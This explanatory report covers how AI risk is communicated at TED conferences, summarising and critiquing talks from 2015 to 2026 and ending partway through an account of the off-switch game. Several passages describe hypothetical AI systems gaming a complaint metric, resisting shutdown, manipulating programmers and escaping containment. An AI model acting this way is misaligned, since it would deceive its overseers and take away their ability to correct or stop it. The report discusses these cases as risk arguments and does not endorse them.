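# Public communication of AI risk by researchers, and the role of conferences such as TED

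## What TED is and why AI researchers speak there

Researchers, and well-known people who take up their arguments, have used books, open letters, interviews and podcasts to tell the public what advanced artificial intelligence could do, including the damage it could cause. Since the mid-2010s they have also used short filmed talks, above all at TED, a New York non-profit that runs conferences and puts most of the talks online for free. In this report, a TED Talk means a rehearsed talk of about 18 minutes or less, given on stage at a TED conference. TED advertises its playlist on artificial intelligence as a source of insights "as well as warnings".

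### How the conference works

Richard Saul Wurman and Harry Marks founded TED in 1984 on the idea that technology, entertainment and design, which give the conference its name, were converging. By TED's own account, the first meeting included demonstrations of the compact disc and the e-book and a talk by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, and it lost money. The founders tried again in 1990, and from then on the conference met every year in Monterey, California, at first by invitation only. In 2001 a foundation belonging to the media entrepreneur Chris Anderson bought TED and turned it into a non-profit. Anderson led it until TED (2025) announced that Sal Khan, founder of the online teaching site Khan Academy, would guide its strategy and that Logan McClure Davda would run it as chief executive. The main conference has been held in Vancouver for more than a decade and moves to San Diego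 in March 2027, with the theme "Our terrifying, exhilarating future".

Anyone can nominate themselves or someone else to speak at TED. TED says that its selection team reviews every nomination, searches for speakers all year, and does not sell places on the stage to sponsors. Speakers are not paid a fee, but they get travel, a hotel, a pass to the whole conference and coaching. TED's staff work with them on the structure of the talk well in advance. All speakers must keep to a time limit, including professors used to giving 50-minute lectures.

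Fortune's *Why TED talks are better than the last speech you sat through* (2014) quotes an interview in which Anderson explained the limit. He said 18 minutes is "long enough to be serious and short enough to hold people's attention", and argued that speakers who have to cut a 45-minute talk must work out what they really want to say. He also thought it was the right length for a video that people share. At an ordinary pace of 140 words a minute, a speaker can say about 2,500 words in 18 minutes, which is not much for an argument with several disputed steps.

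At TED, everyone in the hall hears every talk, one after another, and panels are rare, though TED has staged some debates. A speaker who expects AI to cause disaster and one who finds the idea silly can therefore appear in the same week without either having to answer the other.

### From the hall to the screen

TED posted its first talks online on 27 June 2006. They passed a million views by September, and the next year TED rebuilt its website around them. Total views reached 100 million in 2009 and a billion in the autumn of 2012. TED chooses which talks from its stage to publish online, and hopes to publish most of them. It can distribute a talk through its website, YouTube channels, newsletters, podcasts and social media accounts, and it sells advertising space on all of these, according to *Media*, its page for advertisers. American public radio has carried a programme made from the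 talks since 2012. Translators have put talks into more than 100 languages, and in 2025 AI software dubbed 46 talks into 12 languages, according to TED's *Breaking down barriers*.

TEDx events are separate from TED's own conferences, though viewers easily confuse the two. Since 2009 TED has licensed volunteers to run local events under the TEDx name, and they held more than 4,400 in 2025. The organisers choose the speakers, but TED requires talks of less than 18 minutes and a mix of subjects, bans panels and audience questions, and limits attendance to 100 people unless the organiser has attended a qualifying TED conference. Organisers upload the videos to a shared TEDx channel on YouTube. A talk on that channel warning about AI has therefore not gone through the selection and coaching that a talk at the main conference gets.

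TED also tells TEDx organisers that speakers should base scientific claims on data that experts in the field have scrutinised. This rule suits a talk on vaccines better than one on the long-run dangers of AI. An AI speaker can cite data on present systems, but has to rely on argument and extrapolation when discussing systems that nobody has built yet.

TED's *2025 in Impact* claims that people around the world watched or heard TED's ideas 1.71 billion times that year. It counts over 16,500 new "ideas" (talks and other formats), about 580,000 people at events and 195 million monthly followers. If all 1.71 billion plays had gone to that year's new ideas, they would have averaged around 104,000 plays each. TED's *Ideas change everything* claims higher figures for 2023, with 17,330 ideas and more than 3 billion plays. TED doesn't explain its counting method beside either figure, so the drop in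 plays could reflect a smaller audience, a change of method, or both.

Evidence from outside TED suggests that its popularity has peaked. In *We're way past peak TED Talk*, an October 2025 article for the business site Sherwood News, Jones reported that YouTube searches for "ted talk" were highest in May 2017 and that only one of the 40 most viewed videos on TED's channel was less than five years old. The second finding is weaker evidence, because older videos have had longer to collect views. YouTube also accounts for only part of TED's audience. vidIQ, a company that tracks YouTube channels, estimates that TED's main channel has 27.9 million subscribers and has received about 3.27 billion views over its whole life. A single year's total of 1.71 billion therefore probably comes largely from podcasts, short clips and TED's other channels.

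A "view" on YouTube requires less watching than the word suggests, and the requirement has recently been loosened. Since 31 March 2025 YouTube has counted a view of a Short, its format for videos of up to three minutes, whenever the clip starts or replays, with no minimum watching time. On 24 August 2026 it extended this rule to everything on the site (YouTube, 2026), so a long talk now gets a view as soon as it starts, even if it plays automatically on someone's home page. YouTube keeps the older measure under the name "engaged view", which requires a viewer to click on the video or stay past the first seconds. Some plays of a video as an advertisement also add to the public count, according to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*. The total for a 2016 talk that people still watch therefore combines views counted under more than one definition, and a comparison with a talk posted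 this autumn favours the newer talk.

Counting only YouTube views can also miss most of a TED Talk's audience. Sugimoto, Thelwall and colleagues (2013), in *Scientists Popularizing Science*, collected figures for 1,202 TED Talks in late 2012, from TED's website and from YouTube separately. The median talk by an academic had about 439,000 views on TED's site and about 53,000 on YouTube.

A view count is the number of times a video started playing. Comparing counts from the same site and period gives a rough idea of which talks drew more people. The counts do not show how many different people watched, whether they finished, what they understood, or whether any of them changed their minds.

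### What the speakers are warning about

Some talks on AI are about existing harms, such as biased software, faked videos and lost jobs. Others are about systems more capable than today's and rely on terms that need some explanation.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, rather than in one task such as chess or translation. Some speakers compare it with an average adult and others with the best professionals in every field, so two speakers who disagree about when AGI will arrive may mostly be disagreeing about what it is. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Because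 the definition requires permanence, a catastrophe that killed millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count.

People new to the subject often ask why a machine would harm anyone if nobody told it to. Suppose a firm gives a capable AI system access to its computers and the job of reducing the number of open customer complaints. The system could solve the customers' problems, but it could reduce the number faster by deleting the complaints or disabling the complaint form. It could do this without any ill will, because the firm measured complaints when it wanted satisfied customers. Now suppose a far more capable system with far wider access has the same job, and the staff try to switch it off. The system couldn't reduce complaints any further once it was off, so preventing the switch-off becomes another way of doing the job.

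Programmers and managers see small versions of the first half of that story whenever they reward a number instead of the thing they care about. Researchers disagree about the second half. Those who fear an existential risk think that sufficiently capable systems would tend to resist correction for almost any goal, and that people might not be able to stop them. Sceptics doubt that future systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, that anyone would give them the necessary access, or that the problem would stay hidden until it was too late to fix. Explaining this disagreement takes much longer than the two minutes in which a talk can make the first half vivid.

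### Why researchers accept the invitation

AI researchers probably don't speak at TED for academic credit. Sugimoto and colleagues found that giving a TED Talk appeared to make no difference to how often other scholars cited the speaker afterwards. They also write that many academics believe scientists have a basic responsibility to interact with the public, while some regard popularising as a secondary activity and wonder about the motives of colleagues who do it.

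Researchers who worry about AI have a more specific reason to speak at TED. If they are right, the remedies include laws, treaties and restraint by companies, and the people who would have to bring these about do not read machine-learning papers. TED offers these researchers a coach, a film crew and a large audience in return for a few weeks' preparation. In surveys cited by Sugimoto and colleagues, Americans also had about as much confidence in scientists as in military leaders, and more than in any other group. Heads of AI companies have spoken at TED too, but their motives are more mixed, because when they describe how powerful AI will become, they are also describing their own products.

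TED wants talks about AI. In its account of 2025, it places itself at the intersection of "humanity's greatest possibilities and its most existential risks" and lists AI as the first example.

### Who hears a talk

The audience in the hall is small, and its members are rich or well sponsored. Harff's 2025 article in the San Diego Union-Tribune, *TED Talks moving its flagship event to San Diego*, put the Vancouver conference at over a thousand guests and 80 speakers. Tickets started at $12,500, and donor places, which came with opportunities to meet the speakers, were double that. Jennewein, in the Times of San Diego, gave a typical attendance of 2,000. People may also have to apply, and TED's *Conferences* says that staff read every application. Because attendees chose to come, could pay and may have been screened, a show of hands among them is very weak evidence of what the public thinks.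 Their views may still matter, because some of them control a lot of money. TED says that its Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support large projects, has helped to raise $6.6 billion. A talk that failed to interest the public could still have consequences if it persuaded a few donors in the hall.

The online audience is much larger and more varied. It is also self-selected, though more loosely, by what people search for and what YouTube recommends. Somebody who clicks on a talk about the dangers of AI was probably already curious or worried. Studies that pay a cross-section of the population to watch such a video avoid this self-selection, but many of their participants would never have watched it at home.

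A talk also reaches people who never see it. A journalist writes about it, a colleague mentions it, or an official finds a line from it in a briefing, so they get only a headline or a fragment. The rules at TEDx events make this almost certain, because journalists may not film the talks, and once a talk is online the organisers can send them only the link or a 30-second clip. This second-hand audience may include the people with the most power over AI policy. It is also the hardest audience to study, because nobody counts it.

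### What would count as evidence

The effects of AI talks raise three separate questions: whether the talks change what people believe, whether they inform or mislead people, and whether conferences change the wider debate on AGI among researchers, companies and governments. A talk could change many opinions by getting the facts wrong, or inform its viewers without changing any policy. Sugimoto and colleagues noted in 2013 that there was little information on how TED Talks affect the general population. This is still largely true of talks on AI, so most of the useful evidence comes from studies of other videos, articles and short texts.

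The simplest design is the *before-and-after survey*, in which the same people answer the same questions before and after a talk or video. If 40 in 100 call AI a serious danger beforehand and 55 do so afterwards, researchers without a comparison group can't tell how much of the change came from the talk's content and how much came from demand effects, where people give the answer they think the speaker or researcher wants.

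In a *randomised survey experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to different messages, or to either a message or an unrelated text. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so if their answers later differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause. Most such experiments question people within minutes and pay them to attend to the message, so it is unclear whether the effect would last a week in ordinary life.

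## What speakers have said about AI at TED, 2015 to 2026

Nick Bostrom in 2015 and Sam Harris in 2016 presented the full argument for fearing superintelligence at TED, years before chatbots could write decent essays. Bostrom was a philosopher and Harris was an author and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience, and neither built AI systems. Later speakers have borrowed from their argument, attacked it or discussed other topics.

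### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, spoke as head of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. TED's own editors approved the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site. In it he makes his case in roughly five steps:

1. Small differences between brains have had enormous effects. Bostrom compared Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains have much the same structure, and the 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor are too few for evolution to have added anything very complicated.
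2. Computers have far more room to improve than brains do. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most, against the speed of light in a computer. A brain also has to fit inside a skull.
3. AI that reached human level would soon pass it. People imagine a wide gap between a village idiot and Einstein. Bostrom put the two almost side by side on a scale that runs from zero through mice and chimpanzees, so a machine that had climbed as far as the idiot would overtake the genius moments later.
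4. A superintelligence could be powerful enough to get what it wanted. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their fate depends mostly on what people do.
5. High intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it. A superintelligent machine with the goal of making people smile might put electrodes in their faces. One with a hard mathematical problem to solve might turn the planet into a computer, and treat humans as a threat because they could interrupt it.

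Bostrom described the electrodes and the planet-sized computer as cartoon examples. In both, the goal goes wrong in the same way as the order to reduce open customer complaints.

Bostrom's comparison of neurons with transistors shows what physics allows, but not that engineers will achieve it. His claim that AI will move quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein has the weakest support, because he offered a drawing of the scale and no measurements. Even if all human minds are close together on that scale, AI will pass through the human range quickly only if progress doesn't slow down there. Bostrom expected progress to speed up, in what he called an intelligence explosion, because machines would by then be better than people at inventing.

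He also answered the objection that people could switch the machine off. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, he said, but couldn't, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He doubted that a sealed computer could hold a superintelligence, since human hackers already talk employees into giving away their passwords.

Bostrom wanted researchers to work out in advance how to control AI, but he did not ask anyone to stop building it. He was "fairly optimistic" that they could control it by building a system that learns what people value and whose goal is to act on those values. Stuart Russell (2017), who wrote the standard AI textbook, later presented a related idea at TED.

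Bostrom and his colleagues had asked leading AI experts when there would be a 50 percent chance of AI that could do almost any job at least as well as an adult human. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group of experts. Both dates are more than a decade away, so the forecast can't be checked yet. Bostrom's description of AI in 2015 is already out of date. He said it was nowhere near a human's ability to learn and plan across different fields, and his examples of its breadth were translation and Atari games. In April 2026, according to TED's *Health, wealth and AI* (2026), the software developer Peter Steinberger told the conference about an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) that he had built. He said it had taken nine seconds to improvise a way to translate speech, which he hadn't programmed it to do. This is a single anecdote from the agent's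 maker.

### Harris's three assumptions

Sam Harris gave the talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* at TEDSummit in 2016. He opened by complaining that people enjoy this subject. He said that people find "death by science fiction" fun, but wouldn't call a talk interesting if it told them their grandchildren would starve.

Harris argued that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming has to reject one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is information processing in a physical system. He reasoned that brains are made of atoms and can think flexibly, so other arrangements of atoms should be able to as well. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is so valuable that only something like a nuclear war or a global pandemic could stop them permanently. The third is that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence.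 He placed a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann on a scale of intelligence, and thought it overwhelmingly likely that the scale extends far beyond von Neumann.

All three premises support the claim that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, but a sceptic can accept them and still not expect a disaster. The danger depends on a further premise about what the superintelligence will want. Harris supplied this premise with a comparison to how people treat ants. People don't hate ants, but they destroy them without a qualm when they want to build where the ants live. Unlike the ants, though, people would design the more intelligent being.

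Harris also said that the speed of progress doesn't matter, because any progress is enough to get there. That holds only if the gains don't shrink too fast. If each year's improvement is half the previous year's, machines will keep improving forever, but their total gain will never exceed twice the first year's.

Harris said in the talk that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. A million weeks is about 19,200 years, so he rounded up slightly. The same multiplier gives the 500,000 years he later mentioned for a six-month lead over a competitor.

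Harris multiplied correctly, but his factor of a million is doubtful. He took the ratio between the speeds of chip and brain components and applied it to thinking, which assumes that one step in a chip accomplishes as much as one step in a brain. If a computer needed a thousand sequential steps to do the work of one step in the brain, its advantage would fall from a million to a thousand, and in a week it would do 19 years of human work instead of 19,200.

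Harris also assumed that the machine never has to wait for anything. If 1 percent of the time in a research project goes to growing cells, running trials or building equipment, and none of this gets faster, then even instantaneous thinking makes the project only 100 times faster. A week of machine time would then produce just under two years of progress. That would still frighten a rival government, so the correction weakens Harris's number more than his worry about a race.

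Harris thought that even a perfectly safe superintelligence would cause trouble. It could end most work, and under present arrangements a few trillionaires might prosper while others starved. Russia or China might panic at a rumour that a Californian company was about to switch on a superintelligence. Harris admitted he had no solution, but called for something like a Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to find out how to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, summarised the talk for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. The summary includes the ants, the three assumptions and the 20,000 years, but not the Manhattan Project.

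### An engineer's reply

Grady Booch answered Bostrom by name in his 2016 talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*. Booch was a chief scientist at IBM Research and spoke at TED@IBM, an event TED held with his employer. He had been working on an engineering problem for NASA's planned mission to Mars. Radio signals take 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, so a crew in trouble can't wait for Houston to reply. He wanted to build something like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001*, "but without the homicidal tendencies".

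Booch was calm mainly because engineers teach modern AI systems instead of programming them. They show a system thousands of flowers, or have it play thousands of games of Go. If they taught it law, he said, it would also learn the mercy and justice that are part of the law, so he would trust it at least as much as a well-trained human.

Bostrom had also described AI as something that learns. The two men disagreed about whether a system that has learned what people value will act on those values in situations its teachers never tested. The examples of flowers and Go don't help much with that question, because a teacher can easily check whether the system has learned them correctly.

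Booch made a stronger point when he said that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He argued that HAL could threaten the crew only because it controlled the whole ship, and that nobody is building AI that controls the weather and the tides. A superintelligence would also have to compete with human economies for resources, he said, and people could always unplug it. Bostrom's speculative answers were that the machine might manipulate its programmers, or give people the design for a useful device with a hidden side effect. Both scenarios require people to do the physical work without noticing what it is for.

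Booch misstated an important part of Bostrom's argument. The machines in Bostrom's talk do damage by pursuing goals that people gave them, but Booch said Bostrom feared that machines with an insatiable thirst for information would eventually discover goals contrary to human needs. HAL fits Bostrom's description rather well, since by Booch's own account it chose the mission over human life.

Booch didn't fear a lone attacker using AI, because training such a system takes far more resources than an individual has. But a person can use a trained system without having to train it again. By 2026 TED was describing the "amazing capabilities" that people across the world had found in OpenClaw, Steinberger's agent software. Most of these people presumably mean no harm, but the resources needed for training no longer keep capable AI away from individuals.

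Grady Booch called worrying about superintelligence now "a dangerous distraction" and asked his audience to attend to other questions, such as how to organise society when it needs less human labour. Sam Harris had raised the same question a few months earlier as one of his reasons for worrying.

### TED2023

TED held its 2023 conference about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model behind ChatGPT. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reported that most of the audience raised their hands to say AI excited them, and most did so again to say it scared them. Axios gave no counts, but with a majority each time, some people must have raised their hands both times.

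Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, demonstrated ChatGPT at TED. The Chinese study guide *跟TED演讲学英文* (2024), whose title means roughly "learning English from TED Talks", contains the full text of his session. He asked ChatGPT to suggest a meal and produce a picture of it, a shopping list and a tweet about it. ChatGPT chose the tools itself and sent the ingredients to Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Brockman reviewed the draft tweet and clicked "run" before it went out. He said that people would be like managers, able to inspect the AI's work and change it.

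The demonstrations also showed why a manager might be needed. Brockman gave ChatGPT a spreadsheet of 167,000 scientific papers, and it drew a graph that showed the number of papers falling sharply in 2023, so he had to point out that it was only April. In another demonstration, which was an easy test, ChatGPT checked its claim that two months had passed between two blog posts and corrected this to two months and one week. Brockman also recalled that GPT-4 had at first accepted pupils' wrong sums. Sal Khan, who now guides TED's strategy, spent 20 hours giving the model feedback to help correct this.

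As evidence that AI helps people, he told a story about a sick dog whose owner had been advised by a vet to wait and see. The owner gave the dog's blood test results to GPT-4, which suggested some possible causes and recommended seeing a professional. A second vet used those suggestions to save the dog. The story doesn't show how often owners get bad advice from GPT-4.

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then asked Brockman on stage whether he would open a box that very probably held wonderful gifts but had a 1 percent chance of releasing unimaginable evils. Brockman said he absolutely would not, but argued that the comparison was wrong. He said chips and algorithms keep improving whether or not anyone combines them into a powerful system. If everyone waits, he argued, somebody will eventually combine them all at once, and society will have no time to adjust. He preferred to release systems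 in steps, while they were still weak enough for people to correct their mistakes. He asked the public to learn about the technology and help set its rules.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to favor this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. It holds only if each new system is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on alignment since 2001 and said he had more or less founded the field. TED invited him a few days before his talk, and he spoke for about six minutes without slides. He said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and that at some point a company will build one that is smarter than humanity. He guessed that this was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected a system clever enough to be truly dangerous to differ in important ways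 from weaker ones, so methods that had worked on those might fail. Yudkowsky thought people could solve alignment with unlimited time and retries, but Axios quoted him as saying, "We do not get to learn from our mistakes and try again."

As evidence for smooth progress, Brockman said OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. But he also told Anderson that ChatGPT could add two 40-digit numbers and would often fail when one of them had 35 digits. Developers can evidently predict a score on a familiar test without knowing exactly what the system has learned. Yudkowsky's argument assumes only that this ignorance will persist until the stakes are fatal, while Brockman's assumes it will shrink with practice, and neither man had time to examine the other's claim.

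Yudkowsky declined to predict how an AI would kill people. He said he couldn't predict a top chess program's moves either, but he could predict that it would beat you. However, chess players start with the same pieces, and a strong player who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a fairly weak one. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. Yudkowsky would reply that a cleverer opponent can get hold of these, but his six-minute talk left out that argument.

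In his 2023 TED talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international coalition to ban large AI training runs. The coalition would track sales of the chips used for training and monitor data centres, and its members would have to be willing to risk a war to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that hadn't signed. He said he didn't expect governments to do this, and that he expected everyone to die. Researchers still argue about whether such bluntness helps.

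Yejin Choi thought the problem with AI was that it was too stupid in some ways. TED Radio Hour's *The not-so-intelligent side of artificial intelligence* (2023) introduced her as a computer science professor at the University of Washington and a senior research director at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi described three questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Asked how long 30 pieces of clothing take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, it answered 30 hours. Asked how to measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug, it gave a long procedure that ended with six litres in a jug it had just emptied. Asked whether cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass would cause a flat tyre, it answered that this was very likely.

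Three mistakes chosen by a speaker show that GPT-4 could fail at simple reasoning, but not how often it failed. They also don't show how well the models of 2026 reason, since those are several generations newer. Asking a current model the same three questions wouldn't settle much, because transcripts of the talk have been online for three years and the model may have learned the answers from them. A fair test would need new questions of the same kind.

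Choi's larger claim was that bigger models alone would not produce robust common sense. She compared the attempt to trying to reach the moon by making the world's tallest building taller an inch at a time. Anderson objected that recent progress felt much faster than that. Choi agreed that scale had brought real learning, but said nobody yet knew whether it would be enough. This position is more modest than her original claim and harder to refute with later progress.

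Choi also said that common sense could help prevent catastrophe. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make paper clips kills people to use them as raw material. Choi said it does this because it lacks a basic understanding of human values. Bostrom, however, had told TED in 2015 that being highly intelligent and having a worthwhile objective are separate things. On his view, an AI could understand that people don't want to be turned into paper clips and still do it. If Choi is right, teaching an AI more about people makes it safer, whereas on Bostrom's view this helps only when developers have also given the AI a reason to act on that knowledge.

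Choi complained that only a few companies could pay to train the largest models, and that outside researchers couldn't examine them properly. She wanted smaller models that universities could afford to study, and open collections of data on norms and common sense that anyone could inspect and correct. Axios noted that the day's other speakers said little about jobs, or about AI making the powerful richer at the expense of marginalized people.

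Alexandr Wang feared that the United States would lose an AI arms race with China. He was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for AI and had given its analysis of war damage in Ukraine to the United States and its NATO allies. In *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, Wang (2023) claimed that China already led the United States in computer vision and that the share of its military budget it spent on AI was ten times America's. Because the two budgets differ in size, this doesn't mean that China spent ten times as many dollars. He blamed America's position on armed forces that threw away their data or couldn't get at it, and on technology companies that avoided government contracts, and he wanted both to change. He didn't hide that his own company stood to gain from these changes.

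His main evidence was Ukraine, which had 200,000 troops and 130 aircraft and had held off a Russian force with over 900,000 troops and 1,300 aircraft. But he credited this to drones, AI-based targeting, image analysis and Javelin anti-tank missiles, and his figures don't show how much AI contributed. Scale AI's software had identified more than 370,000 structures across 2,000 square kilometres of Ukraine. That shows AI can read satellite pictures faster than people can, which is useful but not decisive in a war.

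Wang predicted in 2023 that AI would be the dominant force in warfare within ten years. Some of the technology he imagined now exists in civilian form. Jump Associates' *Lessons from TED 2026* (2026) describes Adam Bry of the drone maker Skydio showing autonomous drones at TED that navigate complicated places and track objects. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, also took up Wang's theme in *The AI arsenal that could stop World War III*. He argued that building AI weapons in large numbers may be the surest route to peace because it deters attack. Russia and China could reach the same conclusion, which would lead to the race that Harris wanted a Manhattan Project to prevent.

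### TED2025

Two years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed superintelligence on the TED stage. TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist lists his session at 47 minutes, with a title that includes ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence. The playlist also includes *The AI revolution is underhyped*, an almost 26-minute session with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, appears in the 15-minute *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation*.

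Schmidt's title is a claim about how powerful AI is, and an investor and a frightened researcher could both agree with it. Tristan Harris's title covers both the danger and the promise. Titles are poor evidence of what a speaker argued, but these two show that "for AI" and "against AI" are not very useful labels. At TED2023, Yudkowsky believed in the power of AI more firmly than anyone else, while Choi doubted it but still asked for safeguards.

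Altman's and Schmidt's sessions ran far past 18 minutes because they were interviews. On a disputed subject, interviews have an advantage over talks because the interviewer can challenge the speaker. Anderson had to ask Brockman whether releasing AI systems early was reckless before Brockman explained why OpenAI does it.

WBUR's *Speakers at TED 2025 celebrated AI's potential and warned of its dangers* (2025) introduced a radio report by Ina Fried of Axios on the conference, where technology bosses, anthropologists and poets spoke about both the promise and the risks of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, was among those who warned of the risks.

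### TED2026

TED's last conference in Vancouver had 99 speakers and performers, according to TED's *Au revoir* (2026). Most of the AI talks on its second and third days were about existing products and the people they already affect.

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, warned that 50 million American workers could lose their jobs to AI, and presented a plan to prepare them. That is roughly three in ten of the country's workers. TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026) gives neither a date nor a source for the number, so nobody can yet check it as a forecast. Axios had noted the absence of this subject in 2023.

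Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, blamed social media, educational technology and AI for harming children, and asked people to demand proof that AI is safe before letting children use it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brockman had wanted society to learn about the risks by using the product. Haidt's case relies on his belief that social media harmed teenagers. Jump Associates reports that the psychologist Candice Odgers told the same conference that the data did not support his conclusions.

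D. Scott Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, said that humans should merge with AI, because an AI that stays separate will replace them. He compared this to the merger of two cells two billion years ago that made complex life possible. Sam Harris had made fun of a similar proposal in 2016, saying that people usually resolve their safety worries about a technology before putting it inside their heads. His more serious objection was that building a superintelligence on its own is probably easier than also completing the neuroscience needed to join it to a brain, so companies in a race will do the easier thing first. The cells in Phoenix's comparison had much more time to merge than such a race would allow.

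Two speakers discussed what AI systems are. Steinberger described his improvising agent, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that people are too ready to see an inner life in such machines, since he thinks consciousness is rooted in living bodies. Seth's view may keep people from forming some foolish attachments to AI, but it doesn't address the danger that Bostrom and Harris described, because Harris had said that the machines he described could treat us like ants "whether they're conscious or not".

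Dev Patnaik, who runs the consultancy Jump Associates and has attended TED for twenty years, wrote that Steinberger giggled as he described releasing his software without safeguards. Three years earlier, Brockman had made a point of showing the audience the button he pressed before ChatGPT could post a tweet.

Other talks were hopeful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wanted AI to strengthen human judgment, not replace it, and the effects artist Sam Wickert demonstrated film-making software that left the director in control of each shot. Tekedra Mawakana, co-CEO of the driverless taxi company Waymo, said that it was giving about 500,000 rides a week and that driverless cars could solve the problem of road safety. The number of rides shows that people are willing to use the cars, but showing that the cars are safer requires comparing their accident rates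 per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who had joined the board of the AI company Anthropic the year before, talked about using AI in education.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, gave what Patnaik considered the most provocative talk of the week. She argued that predictions about people gain their power when people believe them, and urged the audience to resist. Patnaik took her to mean that those who call something inevitable are often trying to take away your say in it. Many TED speakers have called AI inevitable. Harris, trying to frighten people into preparing, said that the train had left the station and had no brake. Luckey says that AI in war is inevitable when he argues for building the weapons his company makes.

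### How the balance moved

In 2015 and 2016, speakers argued about a machine that nobody had built, and both sides drew examples from apes, ants and films. In 2023, Brockman demonstrated a working product, and Yudkowsky and Choi cited the same kind of product as a reason for alarm or doubt. By 2026, speakers were talking about jobs, children, surveillance and taxis. TED's summaries of the second and third days mention no talk about human extinction, although Phoenix came close when he spoke of replacement. Patnaik found less awe that year about what technology can do and "more unease about what it's doing to us".

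The dangers that speakers describe seem to have become more immediate, but it is harder to say whether they have grown relative to AI's promise. Bostrom was fairly optimistic, and Booch was more so. In 2023, audience members raised their hands for both hope and worry. Patnaik's ten favourite talks, which included several on health, solar power and the law, are one person's selection, and he has a consultancy to promote.

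These talks can't prove a trend. TED's staff and guest curators chose the speakers, who were not a sample of AI researchers, and a new curator can change the tone of a whole day of talks. The talks people still discuss years later are also likely to be the more extreme ones, so early speakers may seem more alarmed as a group than they were. Booch spoke at an event for one company, while the others spoke at TED's own conferences.

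The balance of voices on TED's playlist also depends on whether one counts talks or minutes. Three of the eleven videos, or 27 percent, feature a leader or former leader of OpenAI or Google, but those three take up 48 percent of the running time. Sorting the talks into hopeful and fearful ones would also require a judgment about Schmidt's title, which could be read either way.

A proper test would start from every talk on AI that TED has published since 2015. Several people would read the transcripts without knowing the speaker or the year, and mark the dangers and benefits each one mentions, using rules they had agreed on beforehand. The test would also need the talks that TED filmed and decided not to publish, which only TED has.

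## What is lost between the technical argument, the talk and the headline

A talk's transcript shows which dangers the speaker mentions, but finding what the speaker left out of the argument requires comparing the talk with the technical work behind it. This is possible for Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who each gave a TED Talk about an idea he had also set out in a paper with colleagues. Alex Turner's appearance at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026 adds a later stage, in which journalists turned a speaker's estimate into headlines. These three cases show who caused such losses, though they are too few to show how often the losses happen.

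### Russell and the off switch

Booch had told his audience that people could always unplug a superintelligence. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) explained why a machine might not let them. His example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. He asked the audience to remember the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which gives the robot's reason to resist being switched off. The system that handled customer complaints has the same reason.

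Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed goals. He proposed building them on three principles: the machine's only objective is to give people what they would prefer, it starts out uncertain what that is, and it learns by watching what people choose. He acted out how such a robot would reason that the human might switch it off, but only if it was doing something wrong. It doesn't really know what wrong is, but it doesn't want to do it, so it should let her. Russell said he and his colleagues could prove a theorem about this, and that people are "provably better off" with such a machine than without it.

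The proof comes from a simple game in *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell. A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to object. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to press the switch or let it go ahead. The robot aims to get the best result for her, but it can only estimate the probability that she would like the action.

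Suppose the action would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If she never makes a mistake, the options are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would harm her.

The paper's first theorem generalises this. If the human always decides in her own interest, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

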